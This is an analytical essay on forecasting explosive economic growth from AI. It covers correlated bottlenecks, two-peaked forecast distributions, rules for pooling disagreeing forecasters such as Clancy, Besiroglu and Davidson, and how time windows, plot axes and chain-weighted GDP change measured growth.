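*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, raises another problem. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe by assigning probabilities to a series of premises, and it notes that adding premises tends to lower the result because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Lists of blockers have the same weakness. If a forecaster gives every objection at least a 5% chance of holding and treats them as independent, nine objections leave at most a 63% chance of explosive growth, and twenty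 leave at most 36%. The forecaster could turn nine objections into twenty just by splitting "regulation" into separate rules for hospitals, courts, banks and so on. Those rules would be strongly dependent, so the longer list should barely change the forecast.

### When dependence lowers the forecast

Carlsmith also pointed out that a conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false, so he treated his estimate as a lower bound. Explosive growth could likewise come from increasing returns, a fast-growing supply of AI workers or a large level effect. Erdil and Besiroglu think research difficulties are very unlikely to block explosive growth because such difficulties would mainly defeat the argument from increasing returns. The supply of AI workers could still grow fast enough to produce explosive growth without help from research.

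Dependence between such routes lowers the forecast. If each of three routes had a 40% chance of leading to explosive growth and they were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 40%. These three routes all rely on AI workers being cheap and able to do most jobs, so they are far from independent.

Some objections, like Clancy's small bottlenecks, matter only in combination. The feedback condition, λ/φ + β > 1, shows how. Suppose research returns (λ/φ) are 0.32 and β is 0.9, for a total of 1.22. If research were harder and its returns were only 0.2, the total would be 1.1. If scarce land and energy instead reduced β to 0.75, the total would be 1.07. Growth would still feed itself in either case. But if both happened, the total would be 0.95, and growth would fade.

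Work left to people can add up in the same way. Suppose automation takes ten years and the elasticity of substitution is one third. If regulation keeps 6% of tasks for people, growth still averages 52% a year. If distrust of AI and customers' preferences each keep another 6%, people do 18% of tasks and average growth falls to 29%. None of the three blocks rapid growth by itself, so rating them one at a time would miss their combined effect.

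Dependence makes problems more likely to occur together. If two problems each have a 20% chance of occurring, and they prevent explosive growth only when both occur, the chance that they prevent it is 4% if they are independent and 20% if they always coincide. Dependence between blockers raises the chance of explosive growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue, but only when each blocker is strong enough to prevent it alone. Dependence between Clancy's small bottlenecks can lower that chance, because they may prevent explosive growth only in combination.

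### Dependence when every factor is a matter of degree

A model with on-off blockers is also of little use for studying the shape of the forecast. If any blocker would hold growth near 3%, and growth would be near 30% without one, the forecast has two peaks whether or not the blockers are independent. Dependence only changes how likely each peak is. Testing whether dependence can create a second peak requires a model in which each consideration can speed up or slow down growth by any amount.

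Suppose growth depends on *n* factors that each multiply it by some amount. Their logarithms then add up. Let each logarithm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*, and let every pair of factors have a correlation of ρ. If their common cause also varies smoothly along a bell curve, the standard deviation of the total is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The total still follows a bell curve, because adding these quantities together always gives another one. A smooth common cause therefore makes the single peak wider without splitting it. ("Peak" here means a peak on a logarithmic axis.)

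With five factors and *s* at 0.5, a typical factor raises growth by about 65% or cuts it by about 40%. If median growth is 5% and the factors are independent, about two thirds of the probability lies between 1.6% and 15% growth. If the correlation is 0.5, that range widens to between 0.7% and 35%. The table shows the effect on the chance of growth above 30%. Each factor is equally uncertain in every column, and only the dependence changes.

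| Median growth | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13% | 18% | 24% |
| 15% | 27% | 33% | 36% | 39% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 67% | 64% | 61% |

Correlation between the considerations moves the probability of explosive growth closer to 50%, whether it starts above or below. If the median growth forecast is below the 30% threshold, explosive growth requires several favourable factors at once, which correlation makes more likely. If the median is above 30%, correlation lowers the probability of explosive growth, because the several unfavourable factors needed to prevent it are also more likely to occur together.

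Allowing for correlation between bottlenecks could narrow the gap between Clancy and Besiroglu. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% puts his median below the explosive range, so someone who reached that estimate by treating bottlenecks as independent should raise it, while someone who reached Besiroglu's 65% the same way should lower it. Besiroglu already allows for correlation, so the correction may apply less to him.

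### When a common cause creates two peaks

A common cause with two possible states can split the forecast. Suppose it shifts every factor's logarithm up by *d* or down by *d* with equal probability, and let *s* now stand for only the independent part of each factor's uncertainty. The forecast is then an equal mixture of two bell curves. Their centres are 2*dn* apart, because the shifts all go in the same direction and add up. Each curve's standard deviation is *s*√*n*, which grows more slowly with *n* because the independent parts partly cancel out.

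As before, two equal bell curves need centres more than two standard deviations apart to produce two peaks. The reason is that a bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. The midpoint between the two centres is a dip only if both curves bend upwards there, so it must be more than one standard deviation from each centre. The condition for two peaks is therefore

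2nd > 2s√n, or d > s/√n

The correlation between any two factors is *d*²/(*d*² + *s*²), where *d*² is the variance they share and *s*² is the variance specific to each. A second peak appears once *d* exceeds *s*/√*n*, which is equivalent to the correlation exceeding 1/(*n* + 1), or one sixth with five factors.

At that point the dip between the peaks is too shallow to notice. With a correlation of 4/(n + 4), the centres are four standard deviations apart, and the curve midway between them falls to about a quarter of the height of the peaks.

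| Number of factors | Correlation at which a second peak appears | Correlation at which the dip falls to about a quarter of peak height |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Having many small considerations is usually a reason to expect a forecast with one smooth peak. But if a common cause with two possible states affects them all, adding more considerations makes a second peak more likely, because more of the independent uncertainty cancels out.

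Under the formula, with five factors and an independent spread of 0.5 each, the forecast has two peaks only if typical growth in the fast state is more than 9.4 times that in the slow state. States centred on 3% and 30% growth barely meet this condition, and the dip between them would be less than 1% below the peaks. For a clear gap, the forecaster would need to know growth within each state to within a factor of about 1.8 (one standard deviation). Few people who expect explosive growth claim to know its rate that precisely. Besiroglu said on Hear This Idea that he was very uncertain about how high growth might be and that it could be far above 30%.

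Two peaks also appear most easily when the two states are equally likely. If one state has an 80% chance and the other 20%, their centres must be about three standard deviations apart before the less likely state produces its own peak.

### Smooth causes and two-state causes

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss two common causes, the elasticity of substitution and the problem-solving power of AI. The first can vary continuously, and presumably the second can too. Unless something turns these gradual differences into an abrupt one, they widen the forecast without splitting it into two distinct outcomes.

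The threshold for accelerating growth doesn't do this over a few decades, because economies just above it take too long to explode. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies this delay for an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up. It cites an estimate of the returns to that research whose 90% interval, 0.727 to 2.094, includes values on both sides of the threshold. In the simplest version of its model, as in the earlier equation for output, the explosion comes after 1/(ε*g*) years, where ε is how far returns exceed the threshold and *g* is the starting growth rate.

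When values of ε near zero are as plausible as slightly larger ones, this formula gives a long tail of late explosions. The chance of waiting more than *t* years falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, and the average wait is infinite. For example, if economic growth starts at 3% and ε is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the explosion takes more than 133 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 667. Smooth uncertainty about returns therefore spreads the possible dates along a continuum.

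Other unknowns are closer to binary. Governments might or might not agree to a worldwide ban on large training runs. AI might become able to do all software research, or it might still need people for some essential part. A forecaster who thinks one of these facts will largely determine the outcome has a better reason to expect two peaks than a forecaster who relies only on the power of intelligence or the elasticity of substitution.

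A large probability of growth near 3% can arise without a two-state cause. The multiplicative model above lets growth fall well below its present rate if enough factors are unfavourable. But if growth would be 3% without AI, and AI can only add to it, then growth is just above 3% in every case where AI adds little. Suppose that AI's contribution has a median of five percentage points and depends on the same five factors, with *s* at 0.5.

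| Growth per year | Independent factors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 4% | 7% | 20% |
| 4% to 30% | 86% | 60% |
| 30% or more | 7% | 19% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the forecast has one sharp peak just above 3% and a long tail of higher rates. A smooth common cause is enough to produce this shape, which resembles the forecast Besiroglu described on the podcast Hear This Idea. Growth of 4% to 30% is still the most likely outcome, but dependence has moved about a quarter of the total probability from that range to growth below 4% or above 30%.

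## How to average models and forecasters who disagree

When two forecasters each predict a narrow range of growth rates with a single peak, their combined forecast can have one peak or two, depending on the averaging rule. Suppose their forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, one centred on 3% growth and the other on 30%. Each has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, so each forecaster thinks growth will probably be within a factor of about 1.65 of the centre.

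### What each pooling rule does to the shape

The linear pool averages the two forecasters' probabilities for each range of growth rates. The result is a mixture of their curves, with both peaks at half their original height. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) reports that most applications still use this rule.

Quantile averaging takes the mean of growth rates instead of probabilities. A quantile is the rate below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. The rule averages the two medians, then the two 10% quantiles, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, medians of 3% and 30% average to √(3 × 30), or about 9.5%, and the combined forecast is one bell curve centred there. Neither forecaster expects growth near 9.5%, because the one with the lower median gives growth above that rate a 1% chance and the other gives growth below it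 a 1% chance.

A third rule multiplies the heights of the two curves at each growth rate, then rescales the result so the total probability is 100%. Any rate that either forecaster considers nearly impossible gets very little probability, which leaves one narrow peak where the curves overlap.

For the two invented forecasters, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Under 5% | 5% to 20% | 20% to 30% | 30% or more |
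|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 42% | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| Average the quantiles, on a log scale | 10% | 83% | 6% | 1% |
| Multiply the densities | 4% | 95% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The single peak in the second row isn't evidence that growth outcomes lie on a continuum. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that quantile averaging preserves the shape of the curves if they all belong to the same family. Averaging two bell curves this way therefore always gives another bell curve, however far apart they are.

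The two peaks in the linear pool show only that two forecasters disagree, so they aren't strong evidence either. If a third forecaster had an equally wide curve centred on 9.5%, the linear pool of all three would be almost flat between 3% and 30%.

### Noisy readings and rival theories

Quantile averaging makes sense when forecasters are estimating the same thing, each with some error. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) uses it because each weather model gives an imperfect estimate of the same quantile, and the errors partly cancel in the average. Similarly, if two economists used the same growth model but estimated its parameters from different data, and forecast growth of 8% and 12%, 10% would be a sensible compromise.

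Averaging makes much less sense if the forecasters hold rival theories and one of them is right. Suppose one thinks AI will get around every bottleneck, and the other thinks a worldwide ban will stop anyone from building it. The average forecast of 9.5% growth is then a poor one under both theories.

The spread of a quantile average also doesn't reflect how much the forecasters disagree. Cooke (2022) shows in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the forecasts are. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, the standard deviation in logarithms is 0.5 for the quantile average and about 1.26 for the linear pool. Two forecasters who both centred their curves on 9.5% would produce the same quantile average as the two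 who disagree by a factor of ten.

The debate over AI and growth includes both kinds of disagreement. Economists measure the elasticity of substitution with error, so averaging their estimates is reasonable. But there are rival answers to whether governments will ban large training runs. A forecaster can average the estimates within each theory first and then average probabilities across the theories.

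### Combining 15% and 65%

For a yes-or-no question, we combine only one probability per forecaster. The arithmetic mean of Clancy's 15% (the middle of his range) and Besiroglu's 65% is 40%, as before.

The main alternative is to average odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Clancy's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, and Besiroglu's are 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Their geometric mean is √(0.18 × 1.86), or about 0.57, which corresponds to a probability of 36%.

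The four-point difference hardly matters here, but it grows quickly when one forecaster is close to certain. If Clancy had said 1%, the arithmetic mean would be 33% and the geometric mean of odds would give 12%. If he had said 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 33%, but the geometric mean of odds would give only 4%. Few people could explain why they gave explosive growth a 0.1% chance rather than 1%, so a rule that depends so heavily on that choice is risky.

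*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean when someone has no idea which of two experts to trust. If one expert says 1% and the other says 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give 5.5%. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better choice for an outsider who has listened to Clancy and Besiroglu and can't choose between them.

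### Which rules have forecast better

The evidence for averaging odds comes mainly from questions whose answers were soon known. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule on predictions by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. The rule averages the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and then multiplies the result by a constant, which can push the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. It outperformed several widely used rules.

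Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, also favour this kind of adjustment. One reason is that forecasters often know different things. If ten people each have a separate piece of evidence for an event and each say 70%, someone who had all ten pieces could be much more confident than 70%.

That reasoning doesn't apply well to Clancy and Besiroglu, who had read much of the same research and heard each other's arguments. For example, doubling the logarithm of their average odds would lower the combined probability from 36% to 25%, even though neither would have learned anything new.

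For whole distributions, the evidence is more divided. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues show that both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a lower variance. This holds if the growth rates are averaged without taking logarithms. They compared the methods on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, and argue that the quantile average can be the better forecast even when the probability average is already overconfident.

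The linear pool, which averages forecasters' probabilities, is known to make the combined forecast too wide when every forecaster's stated uncertainty is accurate. Averaging their quantiles instead can make it too narrow when each forecaster is overconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise. On a graph of cumulative probability, the linear pool averages the curves vertically and the quantile rule averages them horizontally. The proposed rule averages them at an angle in between.

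Cooke's test is more relevant to a small group of experts who disagree. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities from their own fields. The true values were known, and he checked how often they fell inside the combined ranges.

| Rule | Studies in which the forecasts failed at the 5% level | Failed at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Average the quantiles | 28 of 49 | 15 |
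| Average the probabilities | 2 of 49 | 1 |
| Weight experts by past accuracy | 3 of 49 | 1 |

Forecasts fail at the 5% level if, had they been accurate, the true values would have had less than a 5% chance of falling where they did. Only 26% of the individual experts passed this test. The extra width of a linear pool probably helped because most of the experts were overconfident.

Weighting experts by their accuracy gave narrower ranges than the linear pool and the best overall score in 40 studies. However, Cooke helped to develop that method, and it was tested on the same questions used to set the weights. The method also needs a record of comparable forecasts, which nobody has for explosive growth.

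Without such a record, equal weights are a reasonable start. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds that simple averages often beat more complicated schemes. The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the best weights reduce accuracy by more than using those weights would improve it.

None of these tests involved a change in the growth rate of the whole world economy. But Cooke's results and the logic of rival theories both support averaging probabilities, so a forecast pooled across the two camps should usually keep any gap between them. According to Davidson, a 2018 survey of economists about growth to 2100 instead combined each percentile separately, using a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme answers. If one economist had given explosive growth a substantial chance, the combined forecast could have left out that view entirely.

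### How Davidson weighted growth theories

A forecaster can average theories in the same way as people:

P(explosive growth) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(explosive growth, given that theory)

Averaging probabilities matters even more here because some models rule out explosive growth by assumption. Davidson describes two statistical models that forecast average growth of about 2% until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1%. They assume that growth always returns to a constant long-run rate, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. In a linear pool, a 5% weight on such a model lowers the probability of explosive growth by at most a twentieth. In a geometric average of densities, the same weight would make 30% growth about 300 million times less likely relative to 2% growth.

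In his estimate, Davidson gives about 80% weight to theories in which new ideas are the ultimate source of growth, because they fit the historical record. He gives the rest to theories in which growth comes from accumulating machines or skills.

He then considers what would happen if AI could replace human workers. The theories based on ideas imply explosive growth for realistic parameter values. Some of the others do too, so he raises the probability of explosive growth from 80% to 90%. He then lowers it to 80% because the models might fail in an economy so different from today's. Finally, he gives unforeseen bottlenecks a 25% chance of preventing explosive growth, which leaves 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

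This 60% is conditional on the arrival of a "virtual worker", an AI able to do any job a top human worker could do remotely. Davidson gives about a 45% chance that one arrives by 2080, and multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%. He adds about one percentage point for explosive growth without such AI and rounds the total to 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's review therefore misreports Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. His conditional estimate of 60% is close to Besiroglu's 65%, and he says he would have chosen about 75% if he had not broken the question into steps. He doesn't consider any of these numbers robust, and he writes that on another day his overall probability could be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

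His figures also imply a shape for the distribution of growth outcomes. In the table, the column for worlds with a virtual worker comes from multiplying the probabilities at each step of his reasoning. The last column gives his own rounded totals, which add up to slightly more than 100%. He counts growth as explosive only if output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over a decade.

| Growth in output per person | If a virtual worker arrives by 2080 | Overall |
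|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 24% | 65% |
| 5% to 30% | 16% | 8% |
| Over 30% | 60% | 30% |

Davidson called the possibilities "wide open", but he gave the middle range very little probability. In his calculation, growth ends up there only if AI arrives and tends to cause explosive growth, but a bottleneck then caps the growth rate somewhere above 5%. He has no separate branch for automation that spreads slowly over decades, as Clancy expects.

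He also says he did very little research on bottlenecks. If he had given them a 50% chance instead of 25%, the conditional probabilities would be 28%, 32% and 40%, and most of the gap would disappear.

### Models outside their range

Clancy objects to relying on any of these models so far outside historical experience. Economists have to simplify, and they try to do so in ways that make little difference to the question at hand. A simplification that is harmless when growth is 2% might matter a great deal at 20%. Clancy accepts that the models point towards faster growth but doesn't trust their estimates of how much faster it would be.

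Besiroglu pointed to past accelerations and double-digit growth in East Asia. These examples show that a large acceleration is possible, but not that the models can predict its size. Clancy also noted that none of the earlier accelerations came from a sudden increase in intelligence.

The objection also applies to forecasts of slow growth. Most of the standard projections that Davidson reviewed use only data from after 1900 and assume that technology in the leading countries improves at a constant rate. If AI could do all human work, that assumption would also be applied far outside its range. When Davidson cut his estimate from 90% to 80%, he in effect assumed that growth would not be explosive if the models failed. That choice was cautious, but distrusting the models doesn't require it.

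Someone who trusts none of the models could use the historical record instead, but the resulting forecast depends on how they measure time. World growth rose tenfold twice between 5000 BCE and 1900, or once every 3,450 years on average. At that rate, the chance of another tenfold rise by 2100 is about 2%.

Davidson also built a simple model that divides history into periods in which GWP grew by the same factor and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project future growth, it repeatedly picks one of those past changes at random, giving recent ones more weight. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time GWP has doubled. The model gives explosive growth a 50% chance by 2093, although Davidson doesn't take the exact figures seriously.

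If growth started at 3% and rose by 40% each time the economy doubled, it would pass 30% after about 75 years and would spend the last 35 of those years above 5%. The historical record therefore gives some support to a long period of intermediate growth. It gives much less guidance on the overall chance of explosive growth. Estimates based on it range from 2% to 50%, and neither figure accounts for what AI could do.

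The weight given to the models makes a large difference. Without Davidson's deduction for distrust, his reasoning gives a conditional probability of 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. If a forecaster thinks that history alone justifies 10% and gives the models half the weight, the combined probability is 39%. To get down to 20%, the top of Clancy's range, the forecaster would have to give the models only about 17% of the weight. Clancy has other reasons for his low estimate, but distrust of models would have to be very strong to justify it alone.

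### Forecasters who share evidence

Adding forecasters improves an average less if they make the same mistakes. *Forecast combinations* notes that forecasters often have similar training, models and information, so their errors are highly correlated. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

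n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones. Adding more can never bring the total above two.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of averaging into changes in bias, information and noise. Clancy's estimate varies with how he feels, and averaging it with other people's estimates would reduce that noise. But if everyone relied on the same poor estimate of the returns to research, averaging would not remove the resulting bias.

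Multiplying forecasts makes double counting worse. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and two people each conclude that the probability is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying their odds correctly gives 9 to 1, or 90%, if they used separate evidence, but the probability should stay at 75% if both relied only on the same paper.

Averaging probabilities can't produce that kind of false confidence, but it can give one argument too much weight. Davidson's 60% and Besiroglu's 65% both rely on growth theories driven by ideas and on Bloom's data about research productivity. Averaging them equally with Clancy's 15% gives 47%. Treating Davidson and Besiroglu as one source, weighted equally with Clancy, gives 39%. Counting the shared argument twice therefore adds about eight percentage points, though neither average is exact because the definitions of explosive growth differ slightly.

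### Average growth and average output

Even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, a single average can hide what those probabilities imply. Suppose growth has an even chance of staying at 3% or at 30% a year for ten years. The mean growth rate is 16.5%. But output ends at 1.34 times its starting level in the slow case and 13.8 times in the fast one. The mean of those two levels is 7.6 times the starting level, which would take steady growth of about 22% a year.

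The gap widens over time because output in the fast world makes up more and more of the average.

| Years | Mean output, as a multiple of the start | Steady growth that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.165 | 16.5% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 22% |
| 30 | 1,311 | 27% |

Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore report average growth of 16.5% and 22% over the next decade. Someone who planned for the mean output after ten years would expect nearly six times the actual output in the slow world and little more than half of it in the fast one.

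## How the measure, the period and the axis change the shape

The same beliefs can look different depending on whether a forecaster averages growth or output. The picture also depends on the period over which the forecaster measures growth, the scale on the graph, and the method for adding up different goods.

### One jump, several averages

Suppose growth will jump from 3% to 30% a year once AI can feed back into its own production, but nobody knows when. Growth in any single year is then either 3% or 30%, but a ten-year average can lie anywhere between them because the jump may come partway through. If it comes at mid-decade, output grows by a factor of 1.03⁵ × 1.3⁵, the same as ten years of steady growth at 15.7%, even though growth isn't close to 15.7% in any of those years.

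A longer period puts more probability in the middle range. Suppose the jump is equally likely to come at the start of any of the next 50 years.

| Period | Chance that growth averages 3% | In between | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 25 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Years 21 to 30 | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Years 11 to 40 | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Years 1 to 50 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Over the full 50 years, average growth is about equally likely to be anywhere between 3% and 30%, but the highest growth rate in any year is certain to be 30%. So the same belief gives two peaks for growth in a single year, an almost flat line for the 50-year average and one peak for the fastest year. A forecaster who gives a high probability to a ten-year average near 15% may not expect growth to settle there.

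The long-run rate can differ from all of these. For example, if an eightfold level effect is spread over ten years, growth averages about 27% over the decade, but the long-run rate is still 3%. Most published probabilities are about a peak or a decade.

### Which growth rate each forecast uses

Erdil and Besiroglu require only one year of fast growth, while Davidson requires a decade, as Clancy and Besiroglu did in their debate. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Phil Trammell (2026) uses a period in between, forecasting the highest growth rate that lasts long enough for output to rise tenfold. This takes almost nine years at 30% annual growth and just over three at 100%.

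| Forecast | Growth rate in question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | GWP above 130% of its earlier peak in any one year this century | About even |
| Clancy and Besiroglu | At least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more, given advanced AI | 10% to 20% (Clancy), 65% (Besiroglu) |
| Davidson | Output per person growing by over 30% a year for more than a decade | 30%, or 60% given a virtual worker |
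| Trammell | Peak rate above ten times today's, lasting until output has risen tenfold | 50% |
| Anthropic's scenarios | American growth in one year, 2030 | None given |

Besiroglu's definition has varied. On the Hear This Idea podcast, he described explosive growth as roughly a tenfold increase and didn't say how long it had to last, although the host's introduction mentioned a sustained period. This looser definition could explain some of the rise in his estimate between the debate and the podcast.

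Public predictions are often vaguer still. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several, including 10% to 15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which is given in the brief as growth of 100% a year. But two doublings in the decade would require only 15% a year, and four would require 32%.

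Even "30% a year" is ambiguous. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed out that an economy growing by 30% each year becomes about 700 times larger in 25 years, or about 1,800 times larger if the 30% is compounded continuously. A continuous rate of 30% is 35% year over year.

### Two peaks on one axis, one on another

Switching between a linear and a logarithmic axis can add or remove a peak in the distribution of growth rates. On a linear axis, the distance from 10% to 20% growth is the same as from 20% to 30%. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 3% to 30% is the same as from 30% to 300%.

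In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a slow world with median growth of 3% and a 40% chance to a fast world with median growth of 30%. Growth has a lognormal distribution in each world. The standard deviation of log growth is 0.5 in the slow world and 1.0 in the fast one, because the forecaster is less sure about growth in the fast world.

On a logarithmic axis, this forecast has two peaks, at 3% and 30%. Between them, at about 11%, the curve dips to roughly 30% below the height of the smaller peak. On a linear axis, the same forecast has one peak, at 2.3%, and the curve falls steadily from there.

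This happens because a curve's height is the probability per unit of width, and the same range has a different width on each axis. The three ranges in this table are equally wide on a logarithmic axis because each ends at 1.1 times its starting value.

| Growth per year | Probability | Width in percentage points | Probability per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.3 | 15.5% |
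| 10% to 11% | 1.1% | 1 | 1.1% |
| 30% to 33% | 1.5% | 3 | 0.5% |

The probabilities in the second column fall and then rise, which gives two peaks on the logarithmic axis. On the plain axis, the last range is ten times as wide as the first, so the same probability produces a curve a tenth as high, which is why the values in the final column keep falling.

A lognormal distribution with median *m* and log spread *s* peaks at *m* × e^(−s²) on a plain axis. The fast world's peak is at 11%, where the slow world's curve is still falling steeply enough to hide it. If the fast world's log spread were 0.5, its peak would be at about 23%, and the forecast would have two peaks whichever axis is used. The choice of axis therefore matters most for people who, like Besiroglu, expect explosive growth but are very unsure how fast it would be.

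A third option is to plot doubling times. The original forecast then has two peaks again, at a little over one year and just under 18 years. The fast world's peak is more than four times as high as the slow world's, even though the forecaster considers the fast world less likely.

The forecaster gives growth under 5% a 52% chance, growth from 5% to 30% a 28% chance, and growth above 30% a 20% chance. The last figure is half the fast world's 40%, plus a negligible contribution from the slow world. These chances are the same on every axis, because changing the axis stretches or squeezes the area under the curve without moving any of it across the 5% or 30% mark. Two people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the forecast is bimodal, just because they had plotted it on different axes.

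### How a cheap good loses weight in GDP

Changing the axis leaves growth itself unchanged, but the method of measuring GDP can change the growth rate. Economists calculate the growth of real consumption, the main part of real GDP, as a weighted average:

g = Σ σᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good *i*, and σᵢ is its share of total spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. Statisticians update the shares as spending changes, a method called chain-weighting.

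In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described how a good's share of spending typically changes. A new good is expensive, and few people buy it. As its price falls, people buy so much more that its share rises. Once they have nearly all they want, further price cuts shrink its share, as happened with food. GDP growth at any time therefore depends mostly on goods in the middle of this cycle, which may not be the fastest-growing ones.

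Trammell takes this to an extreme in a model where every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, some later than others. He compares the goods to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books instead. In the model, people spend money only on goods that are less than a year from becoming free. As a good approaches that date, its quantity grows faster and faster, but its share of spending falls.

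| Years until the good is free | Growth per year | Relative weight in spending | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

The two effects cancel exactly, so GDP growth stays at 400% a year even though the quantity of every good goes to infinity. The important result is that growth doesn't accelerate. The 400% figure depends on the units Trammell chose and has no significance.

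New goods can even slow GDP growth while making people better off. In another of his examples, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year once they are established. People still have as much food as they would have had without the music. But as they get enough food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1%. This resembles the shift of spending to human work, but it can happen even when machines produce everything.

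### Why Trammell says real GDP is not a quantity

If string quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food as if nobody had ever invented them, but measured GDP would be lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the path an economy takes as well as on what it produces at the start and the end. Trammell told Epoch AI that this is why he doesn't regard real GDP as a quantity. He imagined two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and 2025, but in one the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Their measured growth over those 75 years could differ, even with perfect data.

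An invented example shows how large the difference can be. One group of people spends money only on food, and another only on music. The food lovers have 90% of all income in the first year, and the music lovers have 90% in the second. Output of each good rises by half in one of the two years and stays the same in the other.

| Order of events | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 | Total growth |
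|---|---|---|---|
| Food grows first, then music | 45% | 45% | 110% |
| Music grows first, then food | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Both versions end with exactly 50% more food and 50% more music. But growth is above the explosive threshold in both years of the first version and in the middle range in the second version.

Path dependence disappears if everyone has the same unchanging preferences and divides their spending in the same way however rich they are. Economists call preferences that meet the last condition homothetic. Real people's preferences aren't homothetic, since a starving person spends a much larger share of their income on food than a billionaire. But Erdil and Besiroglu assume homothetic preferences when they model demand for human work, so measured GDP in their model rises exactly in line with consumers' satisfaction. This result is correct for their model but doesn't show that the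 same would be true of an economy full of new goods.

Anson Ho, who interviewed Trammell, thought that "not a quantity" was partly a matter of wording. Physicists call work a quantity, although the work done between two states also depends on the path. His point seems fair, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to use growth to measure how much richer the world will become.

Trammell nevertheless expects GDP to grow extremely fast if machines automate everything. Robots that can build more robots would multiply at a rate equal to the share of output saved times the number of robots each one can build in a year. Octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why robots couldn't do better. In his central case, growth would be roughly one million or ten million times faster than today's, but he thinks it could also be slower than today's.

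He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently keep growth from rising more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, he gives a 25% chance that growth still won't rise more than tenfold, and another 25% chance that it will peak at more than a trillion times today's rate. Overall, this implies a one-half chance of at most a tenfold rise, a one-third chance of a rise between tenfold and a trillionfold, and a one-sixth chance of something higher. Only a logarithmic axis could show this forecast legibly. On a linear axis that reached a trillion times today's rate, the range up to tenfold, which holds half the probability, would take up a hundred-billionth of the width.

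### Whether statisticians would miss explosive growth

Mismeasurement is a separate objection to explosive growth, because better data could correct it. Statistical agencies can be slow to add new products, may collect data too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, and miss some of the value of free goods. Erdil and Besiroglu think such errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. They also expect agencies to have larger budgets and better technology in a much richer economy.

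Their evidence on revisions is less convincing. They note that early GDP estimates in rich countries are not systematically higher or lower than later, more complete ones. But if both estimates omit the same things, they can agree and still be wrong.

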